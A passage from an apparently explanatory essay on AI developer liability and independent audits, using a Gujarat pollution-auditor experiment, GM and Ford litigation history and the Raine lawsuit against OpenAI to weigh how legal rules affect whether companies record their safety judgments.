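An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much such arrangements can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013 that when factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors regularly recorded emissions just below the legal limit even though the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their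 measurements. The auditors then reported far more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

That is the best evidence that any of these approaches can change what companies do, although measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model might help someone build a weapon. The evidence suggests that a law requiring AI audits should stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. Ramakrishnan also suggests extra damages for a developer that injures someone after failing to hire competent, independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and executives could be personally liable for that failure. He doubts that changing liability alone would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to have legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

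### Leaving the law alone

Any law that makes internal records safer for companies could also hide wrongdoing. Lawsuits helped expose Ford's 1973 analysis and GM's notes on Edward Ivey. NHTSA twice considered investigating airbag failures in GM's small cars and decided not to. The public learned about the faulty ignition switches largely because Lance Cooper, a Georgia lawyer, sued GM over the death of a young nurse named Brooke Melton. An engineer working for Cooper found that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number, and Cooper questioned the designer under oath.

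Ramakrishnan cites research that found private lawyers directly helped start some car recalls. The early lawsuits against AI developers may play a similar role. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to release a model before Google did. Only the company's internal records and employees can show whether that is true.

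OpenAI's reply to the Raines also suggests that companies still have good reasons to keep records under present law. OpenAI told the court that it had tested the model thoroughly before release, including for risks to users' mental health, and pointed to its published safety results. A developer without records could not use that defence.

The case for doing nothing depends on whether documentation chill is small. The penalties for destroying evidence don't apply to an analysis that nobody wrote. If developers aren't writing down their most important judgments, unrestricted discovery will turn up test scores and chat messages but not the reasons for accepting a risk, which only a few people will remember.

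Legislators who are unsure how common this is could leave discovery rules unchanged and have judges tell jurors that companies are allowed to weigh cost against risk, and that a written comparison does not by itself prove contempt for human life. Viscusi's follow-up study suggests that even a brief explanation can help. His mock jurors had trouble with long instructions, which is a reason to keep this one short.
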